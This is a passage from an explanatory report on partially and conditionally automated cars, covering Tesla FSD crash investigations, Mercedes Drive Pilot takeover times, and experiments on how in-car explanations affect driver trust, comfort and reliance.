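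Musk's public statements don't always match the warnings. Tesla argues that his statements were about future cars, and that he had cautioned people that Autopilot didn't respond to traffic lights or stop signs. Some were plainly predictions, but in 2016, when discussing improvements to the radar and braking, he said a car with Autosteer on would most likely be able to brake to a complete stop for a large or dense object, whatever the object was. McGee may never have heard this, but it is close to what he believed. In December 2025, when someone asked whether drivers could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", although almost every American state forbids texting at the wheel.

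### Detecting an object and responding to it

Tesla's screen shows the lane lines and nearby vehicles that the software has detected. This helps drivers check the car's perception, because a driver who can see a lorry through the windscreen but not on the screen knows that something is wrong. But when the lorry does appear on the screen, the display may mislead her into assuming that the car will avoid it.

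The Key Largo crash shows why that assumption is unsafe. While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car detected the stop sign, the end of the drivable road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. Tesla says its emergency braking was built to respond to hazards in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road. The car had no function that would warn McGee about what it had detected.

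A driver could hardly work this out from a picture of the surroundings, because the same drawing of a car can represent either an obstacle the software will brake for or one it won't. Marking the objects that the car is responding to could help, but it would add clutter and be no use to a driver who isn't looking.

Drivers also struggle to tell from the display what the system is not doing. In another 2019 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system. Half had received a short explanation of the dashboard icons. Most people in both groups could tell when the car had detected a vehicle ahead, but most struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle was still out of range and the system hadn't detected it. Most of those without the explanation also had trouble recognising that lane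 centering was inactive.

These volunteers were watching a video with nothing else to do. A driver on the road has to notice that an icon is absent while also watching traffic, then decide whether the system failed to detect something or nothing is there.

### When the car doesn't know that it can't see

All this assumes that the software has detected the relevant facts and that the display could show them. In bad visibility, the software may not detect them. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone, which can fail to pick out a vehicle in low sun, fog or dust. If the software doesn't detect the vehicle, it treats the road as clear, so the display shows no obstacle and the car doesn't brake.

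To warn the driver, the software must separately detect from the image that its view is too poor to rely on, even though it can't tell what it is missing. Tesla developed a degradation detection system for this when it moved away from radar. Ideally, the system would warn the driver that the cameras' view is too poor early enough for her to take over.

NHTSA doubts that FSD reliably detects when its cameras are impaired and warns the driver in time. The agency began investigating in October 2024, after four reported crashes. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas equipped with FSD. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the analysis, lists nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that caused an injury. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not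 detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

If the system never detects the glare, the car doesn't have the information the driver needs, so a better display wouldn't help. If it detects the glare too late, the car warns her, but she doesn't have time to use the warning. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres every second, and she would have to look up, find a vehicle that the cameras couldn't detect, and brake.

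A driver can see fog or glare, but she can't easily tell how it affects the cameras. If the car gives no alert in poor visibility, she may assume the cameras are working well enough, though Tesla can fairly say that an attentive driver wouldn't wait for an alert.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA notes that Tesla also said publicly in April 2025 that it had developed a way of processing camera signals that eliminates the effects of glare. When the engineering analysis began, the agency didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and owners presumably didn't know either.

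None of this is a finding that the cars are defective. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Nine crashes among more than three million cars also aren't enough to determine how often the system fails, particularly when nobody has counted how many times it worked. The true number of crashes may be higher, since limitations in Tesla's data, by its own account to the agency, kept it from identifying them all consistently. NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents and the performance of the updated system.

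### What drivers say after a crash

Two crashes in 2026 received a lot of attention because the drivers said Full Self-Driving was on, but neither is good evidence about what drivers believe.

In June a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed through the wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. According to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, examined the car's data. Its preliminary findings, published in July, were that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

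The data record the pedal's movements but don't establish why it was pressed. The driver might have thought the car was driving when his own foot was in control, which would be mode confusion. He might also have meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal, or lost consciousness. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that he said he had switched on FSD while changing the music and then "passed out". Nobody had pressed the brake in the final minutes. By July the cause of the acceleration was still unknown, and the driver faced a manslaughter charge.

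The findings support Tesla's claim that the driver's action caused the crash, as The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports. They don't show that he lied to the police, since he had turned the system on and may not have known that he had overridden it.

The other crash happened shortly before midnight on 13 October, when a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. Police had marked the closure with cones and flares while they dealt with an earlier fatal accident. The car hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. Digital Trends reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators hadn't confirmed at the time that FSD was on, and the California Highway Patrol hadn't released the car's model or software version.

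A driver who has just hit a police car has a reason to blame the software, and one who was asleep can't know what it was doing at the moment of impact. The car's logs could show whether FSD was on, but not whether the driver chose to sleep because he trusted the car or nodded off because he was tired. If FSD was on, investigators would also have to find out why the driver monitoring system let the car continue while he slept.

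## Handing control back to the driver within seconds

Unlike the drivers in the Tesla crashes, who were supposed to be watching the road, a Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching. She might be halfway through an email when the car issues a takeover request, and may know nothing about the traffic around her. She then has a few seconds to find out what is happening and start driving, and any explanation the car gives has to fit into the same few seconds.

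### From the alert to the steering wheel

Suppose a lorry has broken down in a driver's lane and the car signals her to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes her response in stages. She perceives the signal, processes it, selects a response, moves her hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes.

The driver has to notice the alert before she can respond, and she can easily miss a silent icon while reading. In the few experiments that made a direct comparison, drivers took control about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request included a sound or a vibration than when it was only visual.

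A driver who looks up from an email to take back control may still be thinking about it. *Will drivers cognitively disengage from previous tasks* (2026) calls this "attention residue" and finds that drivers' motivation, their tendency to mind-wander and the demands of the driving all predicted how much of it they reported. People may not be good at judging where their attention is, so these self-reports may be inaccurate.

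Next she has to rebuild her situation awareness. Before she can choose sensibly between braking and changing lanes, she needs to see that the lorry is stationary, check whether the next lane is free, and judge how fast the cars behind are approaching. Eriksson concluded that visual displays can help drivers pick the correct manoeuvre during a takeover.

Finally, the driver has to put the phone down. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover, while looking at a screen without holding it added 0.29 seconds. They also cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. Putting the phone in a holder would therefore make takeovers quicker, though the driver still wouldn't know any more about the lorry.

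### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

These figures measure how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button, not how long they took to understand the scene. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, for example, measured the time until the driver pressed a "takeover" button, which a driver can do without checking any mirrors.

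Indirect evidence suggests that drivers need longer to understand a situation than to take over. According to an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers took over after an average of 1.14 seconds when they had three seconds available, and after 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Drivers with more time often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Those with less time presumably skip some of this, so a driver who takes over quickly may be reacting before she understands what is happening. Some studies found fast responses that were hazardous, with severe braking or steering.

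Reviews that considered takeover quality arrived at much longer times than 2.72 seconds. One concluded that less than seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that ten seconds seems adequate. Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, cites research in which drivers rated 12 to 18 seconds as the most appropriate warning for non-urgent events such as leaving a motorway.

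Drivers on the road may take even longer than these times suggest. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most of the studies tested each person in several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, whereas an owner on the road might go months between requests. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one, and they warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

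Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, in which a human secretly simulates the automation. The assessors said continuous situation awareness was necessary for trusting the system and for acting. The sample was small and the assessors are unusually skilled drivers, but their view poses a problem for Level 3 cars, whose main attraction is that the driver can do something else.

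### Ten seconds in a Mercedes

Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz offered in cars sold to the public. According to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026), the driver could check her phone on the motorway while the system was in control, but had to be ready to resume driving within ten seconds of a prompt. She also had to take over when the car left the motorway or no longer met the system's other operating conditions. Regulations govern the length of the takeover period.

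The deadline covers very different situations. A driver who gets a prompt shortly before her exit probably already knows why. If the prompt comes in the middle of a traffic jam, she may have to work out whether there is a hazard ahead or the system has reached one of its limits.

The car keeps moving while the driver takes back control. In Germany, Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h, according to Carscoops. At 90 km/h, a car covers 25 metres every second. The times below are assumptions for a driver who makes sure she understands the scene before she acts. In practice, some of the stages would overlap.

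| Stage | Assumed time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| Looking up at the road | 0.5 s | 12.5 m |
| Working out what is around her | 3 s | 75 m |
| Deciding whether to brake or change lanes | 1 s | 25 m |
| Putting the phone down and taking the controls | 1 s | 25 m |
| Total | 6 s | 150 m |

If the broken-down lorry was 250 metres away when the alert sounded, and the car kept its speed, she has 100 metres left. Hard braking would stop the car in about 40 metres on a dry road. Gentle braking would take just over 100 metres, so she has to brake fairly firmly or change lanes. If she needs three more seconds to understand the scene, she has 25 metres left and can't stop in time.

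A driver with the average takeover time from the meta-analysis would have touched the controls after 68 metres. She would have had plenty of room to stop, but if she swerved then, she might not have checked the next lane first.

Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class unveiled in January 2026, and electrive reported that the updated EQS, its electric counterpart, would also leave it out. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* confirms that the revised S-Class lacks the system, and Consumer Reports states in its guide to the car that it "isn't currently offered". The replacement is MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Mercedes markets as "Level 2++". This is partial automation, so the driver has to watch the road again.

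Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, describes Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, as "temporarily scrapped" a little over two years after its American debut in late 2023. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation and what the system offered customers. In the United States, Drive Pilot had worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. Mercedes may bring Level 3 back, and is now developing a system for speeds of up to 81 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, so its sensors would have to detect a stationary lorry from much further away than at 40 mph to give the driver the same warning.

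### Explaining the takeover afterwards

One way to avoid distracting the driver is to delay the explanation until she has dealt with the situation. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) tested this with 40 people in a driving simulator. Half received explanations after taking over, and the other half, the control group, received none. Everyone experienced three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. The participants rated their trust before and after each takeover, and their acceptance of the system before and after the whole drive.

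The people who received explanations felt more strongly that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. But they didn't accept the system more readily than the control group, as both groups rated it highly throughout. The researchers concluded that explanations had no impact on trust either, although after a takeover caused by roadworks, trust fell in the group with explanations and stayed the same in the control group.

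That fall in trust could be a good sign, though it might disappoint a manufacturer. If drivers learned from the explanation that the car can't handle roadworks, they had a reason to trust it less there. We can't tell from the experiment whether their trust became better calibrated, because that would require comparing it with how well the system handles roadworks.

Drivers can also feel that they understand a system when they don't, like the overconfident owners in the study by Carney and colleagues. An explanation after each takeover might correct drivers' mental models, or it might just make them more confident. To find out, researchers would have to ask drivers to predict when they would next have to take over.

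### Showing uncertainty before the alert

An alternative is to start earlier and continuously show the driver how reliable the system is. *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which a display modelled on a heartbeat conveyed changes in the system's reliability. Drivers monitored the car more often and took over better, but the display took up too much of their attention. This would be a particular drawback at Level 3, where the driver is supposed to be free to look at something else.

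Coloured lighting at the edge of the driver's vision might avoid the problem, because she can notice a change of colour without looking directly at it. Huang and colleagues tested this with 54 people, most of them students, in a driving simulator. The lights went from green to yellow to red as the car became less certain. They stayed steady, flashed, or brightened and dimmed as if breathing, depending on the group. Half the participants also saw a short written reason when the lights turned red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low".

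The researchers analysed the takeovers in the most dangerous scenarios. In one, the car drove into thickening fog and detected a stopped vehicle 33 metres ahead, which gave the driver three seconds to take over. The rhythm of the lights made no significant difference to any of the four measures of takeover performance, but flashing and breathing lights increased the drivers' workload.

Drivers who saw the written reasons reacted faster and left more time before a possible collision. However, they kept to their lane less steadily, though this difference was barely statistically significant, and rated the car as less useful and less acceptable. The reasons had no significant effect on trust or on how much of the time drivers looked at the road.

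Drivers may have taken over faster mainly because the text about fog gave them an extra early warning, rather than because they understood why the car needed help. The text appeared before the takeover alert and didn't mention the stopped vehicle, and some drivers took over before the alert came. A message with no reason in it, such as "Get ready to drive", might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

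Huang and colleagues recommend breathing lights when safety is the priority, partly because these lights raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal. This seems like weak support, because the more aroused drivers didn't take over any better. All the groups had coloured lights, so the experiment also can't establish whether showing uncertainty this way is better than not showing it.

Early warning is easier when the takeover is scheduled, such as before a motorway exit. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested multi-stage requests for these takeovers, and its findings favour structured requests that use more than one sense. But a car can't warn the driver about a lorry before its sensors detect it.

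### Putting the reason in the alert

Some information does seem to help at the moment of takeover. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, 45 people watched videos of a car on the road and responded to takeover requests that were either generic or specific to the task they had to perform. They responded faster to the specific requests, even when another task interrupted them between the request and the takeover, as a phone call might. The participants weren't driving, though, so faster responses may not mean safer takeovers.

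More general information helped less in an online experiment with 225 people. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information against a baseline with no information display. People gave the informative designs better ratings, much as impressions improved in the study by Körber, Prasch and Bengler. This study also measured situation awareness objectively, and abstract information didn't improve it.

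Wang found a similar conflict between what drivers like and how they perform. She had 39 people drive a simulated Level 3 car. While they were driving manually, a voice assistant warned them of hazards by saying what was ahead ("Static obstacles in your lane ahead"), what would happen next ("Your lane will be blocked in 600 feet"), or both. Drivers preferred more information, but her results suggested it might slow their responses to hazards. These drivers already had control of the car, so the result is about warnings rather than takeovers. But a driver who has just looked up from her phone is unlikely to find a longer message easier to handle.

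Explanations can also lead drivers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a voice assistant either volunteered what was happening and why, or gave that information on demand. Drivers with the on-demand assistant complied with fewer takeover requests when only 67% of its information was accurate than when all of it was, while drivers whose assistant volunteered the information complied about as often either way. It is usually safer to obey an unnecessary takeover request than to ignore a necessary one, so the compliance may have done little harm in this setting. It would be more worrying if drivers believed an inaccurate assurance that the road was clear just as readily.

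### How much to tell the driver

A driver who knows the reason for an alert can look in the right place and choose the right response, but reading or listening to an explanation takes time and attention that she needs for the road. At 90 km/h, the car travels 50 metres while she looks away for two seconds to read a message. Speech leaves her eyes free, but she may wait for the sentence to end before she acts.

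The case against explaining the handover looks stronger for the last few seconds. The better results came from cues specific to the driver's task and from text that appeared before the alert. Abstract information didn't improve situation awareness, and longer warnings may have slowed drivers down. None of these experiments is decisive, since they tested different messages on different tasks, mostly with simulators, videos or computer screens. Still, they suggest that an urgent alert should contain only what helps the driver act, such as "Stopped lorry in your lane". "Low confidence in forward perception" might explain more accurately why the car returned control, but the driver could do very little with it.

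A short alert can be useful even if it doesn't reduce the average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating where the hazard was didn't make drivers take over any faster, but they suggest that such requests might still improve the quality of the takeover by helping drivers understand the situation. For example, a driver might take just as long to grab the wheel but steer away from the lorry rather than into the car beside her.

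The fuller explanation can wait until the driver has time for it, perhaps once the car is parked. She could then learn that the system had trouble with the temporary lane markings, and expect to take over the next time she approaches roadworks. This assumes that the car can detect that it needs help and identify the reason. It may not detect a problem that its sensors miss, as NHTSA suspects of Tesla's cameras in glare and fog. In that case the car makes no takeover request, and a driver who is legitimately reading her email has no reason to look up.

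## Experiments with cars that explain themselves

Takeovers are rare, but on an ordinary trip a car makes dozens of small decisions that it could explain, such as braking for a cyclist, waiting at a junction or changing lanes to pass a parked van. People have more time to take in these explanations because they don't have to grab the wheel within seconds. But a car that talks throughout the trip also has many more chances to annoy them or get something wrong.

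### What the car is doing, and why

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) described a simulator experiment that much of the later research builds on. They put 64 university students, half of them women, behind the wheel of a cut-down Ford Mustang that faced three large screens. The students drove a 12 km course themselves for about half an hour, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Shortly before it braked, one group heard a voice say what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), a second heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard nothing.

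The researchers recorded six aspects of the driving: collisions, speeding, red lights, missed stop signs, driving time, and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last differed significantly between the groups. Drivers who heard "Car is braking" without a reason ran over the road's edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. That gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

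However, drivers who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") did about as well as drivers who heard nothing. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against announcing an action without its reason than for explanations in general.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive about steering, which was still their job. This explanation, a kind of mode confusion, is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask drivers who they thought was responsible for what. The result could also be a fluke. If the messages had no effect on driving, six independent measures would produce at least one statistically significant difference about a quarter of the time. The difference in road-edge incidents was stronger than the usual threshold for statistical significance requires, but each group had only about 16 drivers.

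Drivers' opinions didn't match their performance. Those who heard a reason rated the car a little over half a standard deviation higher on a score that combined how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed. But Koo and colleagues report that drivers who heard the combined message, which went with the safest driving, felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, while those who heard only the reason felt best. The finding about feelings needs some caution because the researchers state that higher scores mean better feelings, yet they give a higher score to the group they say felt worst.

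The researchers think the longer message gave drivers too much to process at once. They recommend using it only in critical situations and giving the reason alone at other times. If they are right, a manufacturer that chose its messages by customer preference would pick the wrong one for emergencies.

### Vague explanations and detailed ones

The Stanford car always identified the obstacle correctly. Real perception software sometimes mistakes a van for a bus, and a detailed explanation will reveal the mistake to anyone who can see the van. Engineers would want to know about the mistake, but it might just frighten a passenger, even if the car drives well. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Oxford with 39 people in virtual reality headsets.

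Each person took three rides of about four minutes as the passenger of a Level 4 car, in varying order. On one ride, the spoken explanations were deliberately vague. The voice called cars and bicycles "vehicles", pedestrians "road users", and a traffic light a "traffic sign", without stating its colour. On the other two rides, the explanations were detailed, but some were wrong. One ride had one error in 22 explanations (about 5%), when the voice called a car a van. The other had 12 errors in 24 (50%), such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or saying that a green light was switched off. None of the errors affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions throughout.

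After each ride, the passengers rated how safe and how anxious they had felt, and how much they had wanted to take over, on seven-point scales. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The averages were as follows:

| | Vague | Detailed, 5% wrong | Detailed, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
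| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors made passengers more anxious than they were on either of the other rides. They also felt significantly less safe than on the ride with one error. The wish to take over differed significantly only between the ride with vague explanations and the ride with frequent errors, so there is no clear evidence that adding errors to detailed explanations increased that wish. Passengers' responses also varied a lot. Kendall's W, which would be 1 if everyone had ranked the three rides in the same order, comes to only about 0.17 for anxiety, 0.10 for safety and 0.08 for the wish to take over.

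Omeiza and colleagues had expected passengers to feel safer with vague explanations, but passengers didn't. The researchers go further and conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when the car's perception is nearly perfect. The ratings don't really support this, since 4.93 and 4.89 are practically the same, but the written comments give it more support. Ten passengers described the explanations on the nearly accurate ride as plausible, compared with two on the vague ride, where others complained that the wording was vague or unintelligible.

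One passenger liked the vague wording, writing that general words like "vehicle" made it feel as if the car understood its surroundings better, because the explanation was correct. This is worrying because "vehicle" would be correct whether the software had recognised a bus or mistaken it for a van, so passengers could not tell from the explanation how well the car identified traffic.

Passengers had a fairly good reason to be more anxious on the worst ride, because the car couldn't tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. The extra anxiety was unreasonable in one sense, since the researchers had made sure that the errors were harmless, but the passengers couldn't know that. Four minutes without a crash is very little evidence that a car is safe. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions. That is a sensible way to treat such a car, but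 it takes away much of the benefit of being a passenger.

### Wrong explanations for identical driving

The three Oxford rides followed different routes, so small differences in traffic might have affected the ratings. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) kept the driving the same and changed only the explanations. They showed 232 people, mostly young and about three-quarters women, videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine scenes, randomly chosen from 27, and watched each scene three times with different explanations. The researchers later dropped three scenes because the car had driven imperfectly in them.

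In a scene where the car brakes for a pedestrian, the accurate version announced "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist. A third got the action wrong as well, announcing that the car was merging right when it was slowing down. The explanations appeared on the dashboard and came over the speakers at the same time. After each video, people rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on it or take control in that situation:

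| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People disliked wrong explanations, and they also lost confidence in the car's driving, even though they had watched it drive in exactly the same way. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and scenes, a wrong reason lowered their confidence rating by 1.46 points, and a wrong reason and a wrong action together lowered it by 2.29. If doing what the car announced would have caused a crash, the rating was a further 0.45 points lower than for other errors of the same kind.

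Whether viewers are wrong to mark the car down for a wrong explanation depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the explanation and the steering rely on the same perception software, a wrong explanation is a symptom of a fault that might affect the driving next time, so it is reasonable to mark the car down. If a separate program writes the explanations and has no influence on the driving, an error reveals very little about how well the car drives. People watching a video or riding in a real car usually can't tell which kind of system it uses.

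Kaufman and colleagues recommend that designers who can improve only one part of an explanation first make sure the car describes its action correctly. Their results support this only weakly. On all four measures, a wrong reason alone did more damage than misdescribing the action then added. They didn't test a misdescribed action with the right reason, because they thought that combination would be implausible, so they couldn't separate the two effects. But passengers can easily catch a misdescribed action, because they can feel whether the car is braking. Announcing the action therefore carries a risk and, going by the Stanford experiment, brings little benefit on its own.

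The method probably exaggerated the effect of the errors. People who see the same scene three times with only the words changing will soon notice that the study is about the words. Afterwards, participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their choices than the car's driving ability. Someone who hears one wrong explanation during a long trip might hardly notice it. Neither this study nor the Oxford one included videos without explanations, so we can't tell from them whether a mediocre explanation is worse than none.

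### Why more trust isn't the same as better understanding

These experiments measured comfort, trust, understanding and appropriate reliance, which people often treat as one thing. An explanation can improve any of them without improving the others. Suppose a passenger hears "Slowing for roadworks". She may feel less tense (comfort), be more confident that the car will get her there safely (trust), or be better able to predict what it will do at the next set of cones (understanding). If she is able to take over, she may also become better at leaving the car alone when it can handle the situation and stepping in when it can't (appropriate reliance).

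*Why Not Explain?* (2021), an earlier Oxford study of 101 people, found that causal explanations improved people's understanding of driving events but didn't directly raise their trust. A soothing voice might do the opposite, making passengers more trusting without teaching them anything. Kaufman and colleagues found no overall change in people's general trust in self-driving cars from before the videos to after. But people became less confident that they understood why these cars make their decisions, which a study that measured only trust would have missed.

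Raising trust doesn't necessarily make it better calibrated. In a hypothetical example, a driver meets 100 situations, and her car can handle only 50 of them. Each time, she either lets the car drive or takes over.

| | Relies on the car when it can cope | Relies on the car when it can't | Total reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 | 60 |
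| Reassuring explanation | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Informative explanation | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 | 80 |

The reassuring explanation increases the driver's reliance on the car by the same amount whether or not the car can handle the situation. She makes ten fewer unnecessary takeovers, but she also lets the car drive in ten more situations that it can't handle. She still makes 60 correct decisions, but more of her mistakes are dangerous. The informative explanation helps her tell the situations apart, so she makes 80 correct decisions while relying on the car as often as she did before. A researcher who measured only her overall reliance would recommend the reassuring explanation and conclude that the informative one didn't work.

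None of the three experiments could have detected this difference, because the automation never failed in any of them. The Stanford car braked for real hazards, the Oxford car avoided every collision, and Kaufman and colleagues removed the scenes with imperfect driving. Someone who trusted these cars completely would have been right every time. To find out whether explanations improve calibration, an experiment needs to include some situations that the car can't handle and measure whether people rely on the car less in those situations than in the others.

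Measuring decisions as well as feelings would help. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Tanevska, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) partly does this in an online study of 206 people. In one scenario, the car slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no apparent reason, and then a school comes into view from behind some trees. Participants saw either a minimal dashboard display or one full of information, and chose what to do, from checking their phones to taking control. How they moved between these choices depended on the amount of information, the scenario and their own background. But they were imagining themselves in computer-generated pictures, and a change in what people choose isn't necessarily an improvement.

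### When the car should speak

Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations build trust only if people hear them before the car acts, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told the magazine that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much". Similarly, in the experiment by Körber and colleagues, explaining takeovers afterwards improved people's sense of understanding but not their acceptance of the system.

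Besides building trust, an early explanation lets passengers object before the car acts, for example when it is about to take another route around an accident. A later explanation can still prepare a driver for her next trip, but a trust rating taken during the first trip won't measure that benefit.

The passenger's activity matters too. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two ways of deciding when a voice should speak. Its 41 participants, all aged 19 to 30, sat in the front passenger seat of a fully automated car in virtual reality. They watched the road, counted things on a phone with breaks for advertisements, or watched a video on the phone. In one half of the experiment, the voice commented on every event as it happened. In the other half, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and the passenger's activity. The researchers had fixed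 these choices in advance, so the system didn't have to detect what the passenger was doing.

On seven-point scales, people rated the selective voice lower for interruption (an average of 2.14 compared with 3.71). They also found its communication a little more appropriate (5.09 compared with 4.50) but less useful (3.71 compared with 4.51). Average trust was nearly identical, at 4.96 and 4.95.

The loss of usefulness came from situations where the selective voice stayed silent. This is almost bound to happen when researchers ask people how useful they found a message they didn't get. When the voice instead delayed news of a later arrival time until a break in the passenger's task, people found this more appropriate and less disruptive, and the news was no less useful. A warning about an emergency vehicle is of little use after 20 seconds, and the selective voice gave it immediately.

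Participants disagreed about silence most clearly when a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. They were watching the road and could see the pedestrian, so an announcement told them only that the car had detected the pedestrian too. Those who were happy with silence thought it was pointless to announce the obvious, while others missed the confirmation. On average, participants found silence about as appropriate as the announcement.

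One result suggests treating the smaller differences with caution. Both versions of the voice played the same recording at the same moment for the emergency vehicle, but people rated it as more of an interruption in the selective half of the experiment (2.46 compared with 1.90). A voice that is usually quiet may be more startling when it speaks, or the ratings may shift by about half a point for reasons unrelated to the message.

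Word choice also matters, because a message can be more informative without being longer. People who worry about overloading passengers sometimes overlook this. "Obstacle ahead" is as short as "Car is braking" and far more useful to someone who can already feel the brakes. "Cyclist ahead" takes no longer to hear than "vehicle ahead". The Oxford passenger who asked to hear that the light was red or green, rather than that there was a "traffic sign", wanted this kind of precision.

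### Who is listening

People's reactions varied with how much they already trusted self-driving cars. Among people who watched Kaufman and colleagues' videos, prior trust correlated with comfort (0.52) and with confidence in the car's driving (0.51). People who considered themselves knowledgeable about self-driving cars also gave higher ratings, though the link was weaker. In the study by Hamid and colleagues, prior trust correlated with finding the selective voice more appropriate than the constant one (0.79). Trusting passengers were comfortable with silence where sceptical ones wanted to hear that the car had seen the pedestrian.

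People's willingness to rely on a self-driving car depends on the situation as well as the person. People who watched the Kaufman videos were less comfortable relying on the car in scenes they considered risky. But once the researchers had accounted for risk, people were more willing to rely on it in scenes that were hard to drive, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. In his dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) argues that most designers and researchers wrongly treat all people and situations alike, and that cars should adapt what they communicate to both.

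Adapting explanations to people's preferences seems right for passengers, who mainly need to be comfortable and to know when something is wrong. But it could be dangerous for a driver who has to supervise the car. If she trusts the car too much, she will probably find its explanations tiresome, and a car that responded by explaining less would remove information from the person most likely to overrely on the car. A safer design might let her turn off routine commentary but not messages about the car's limits.

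### How well do short simulations predict real journeys?

Participants in these experiments were in no physical danger. Someone watching a video at home can say she would take control without having to do it in traffic, and someone wearing a headset can notice a wrong explanation calmly. On a real road, the same error might alarm her much more, or it might matter less because she has somewhere to be and is thinking about something else. The participants were also mostly young, and many were students, so they may not represent older passengers or people who can't see a dashboard display well.

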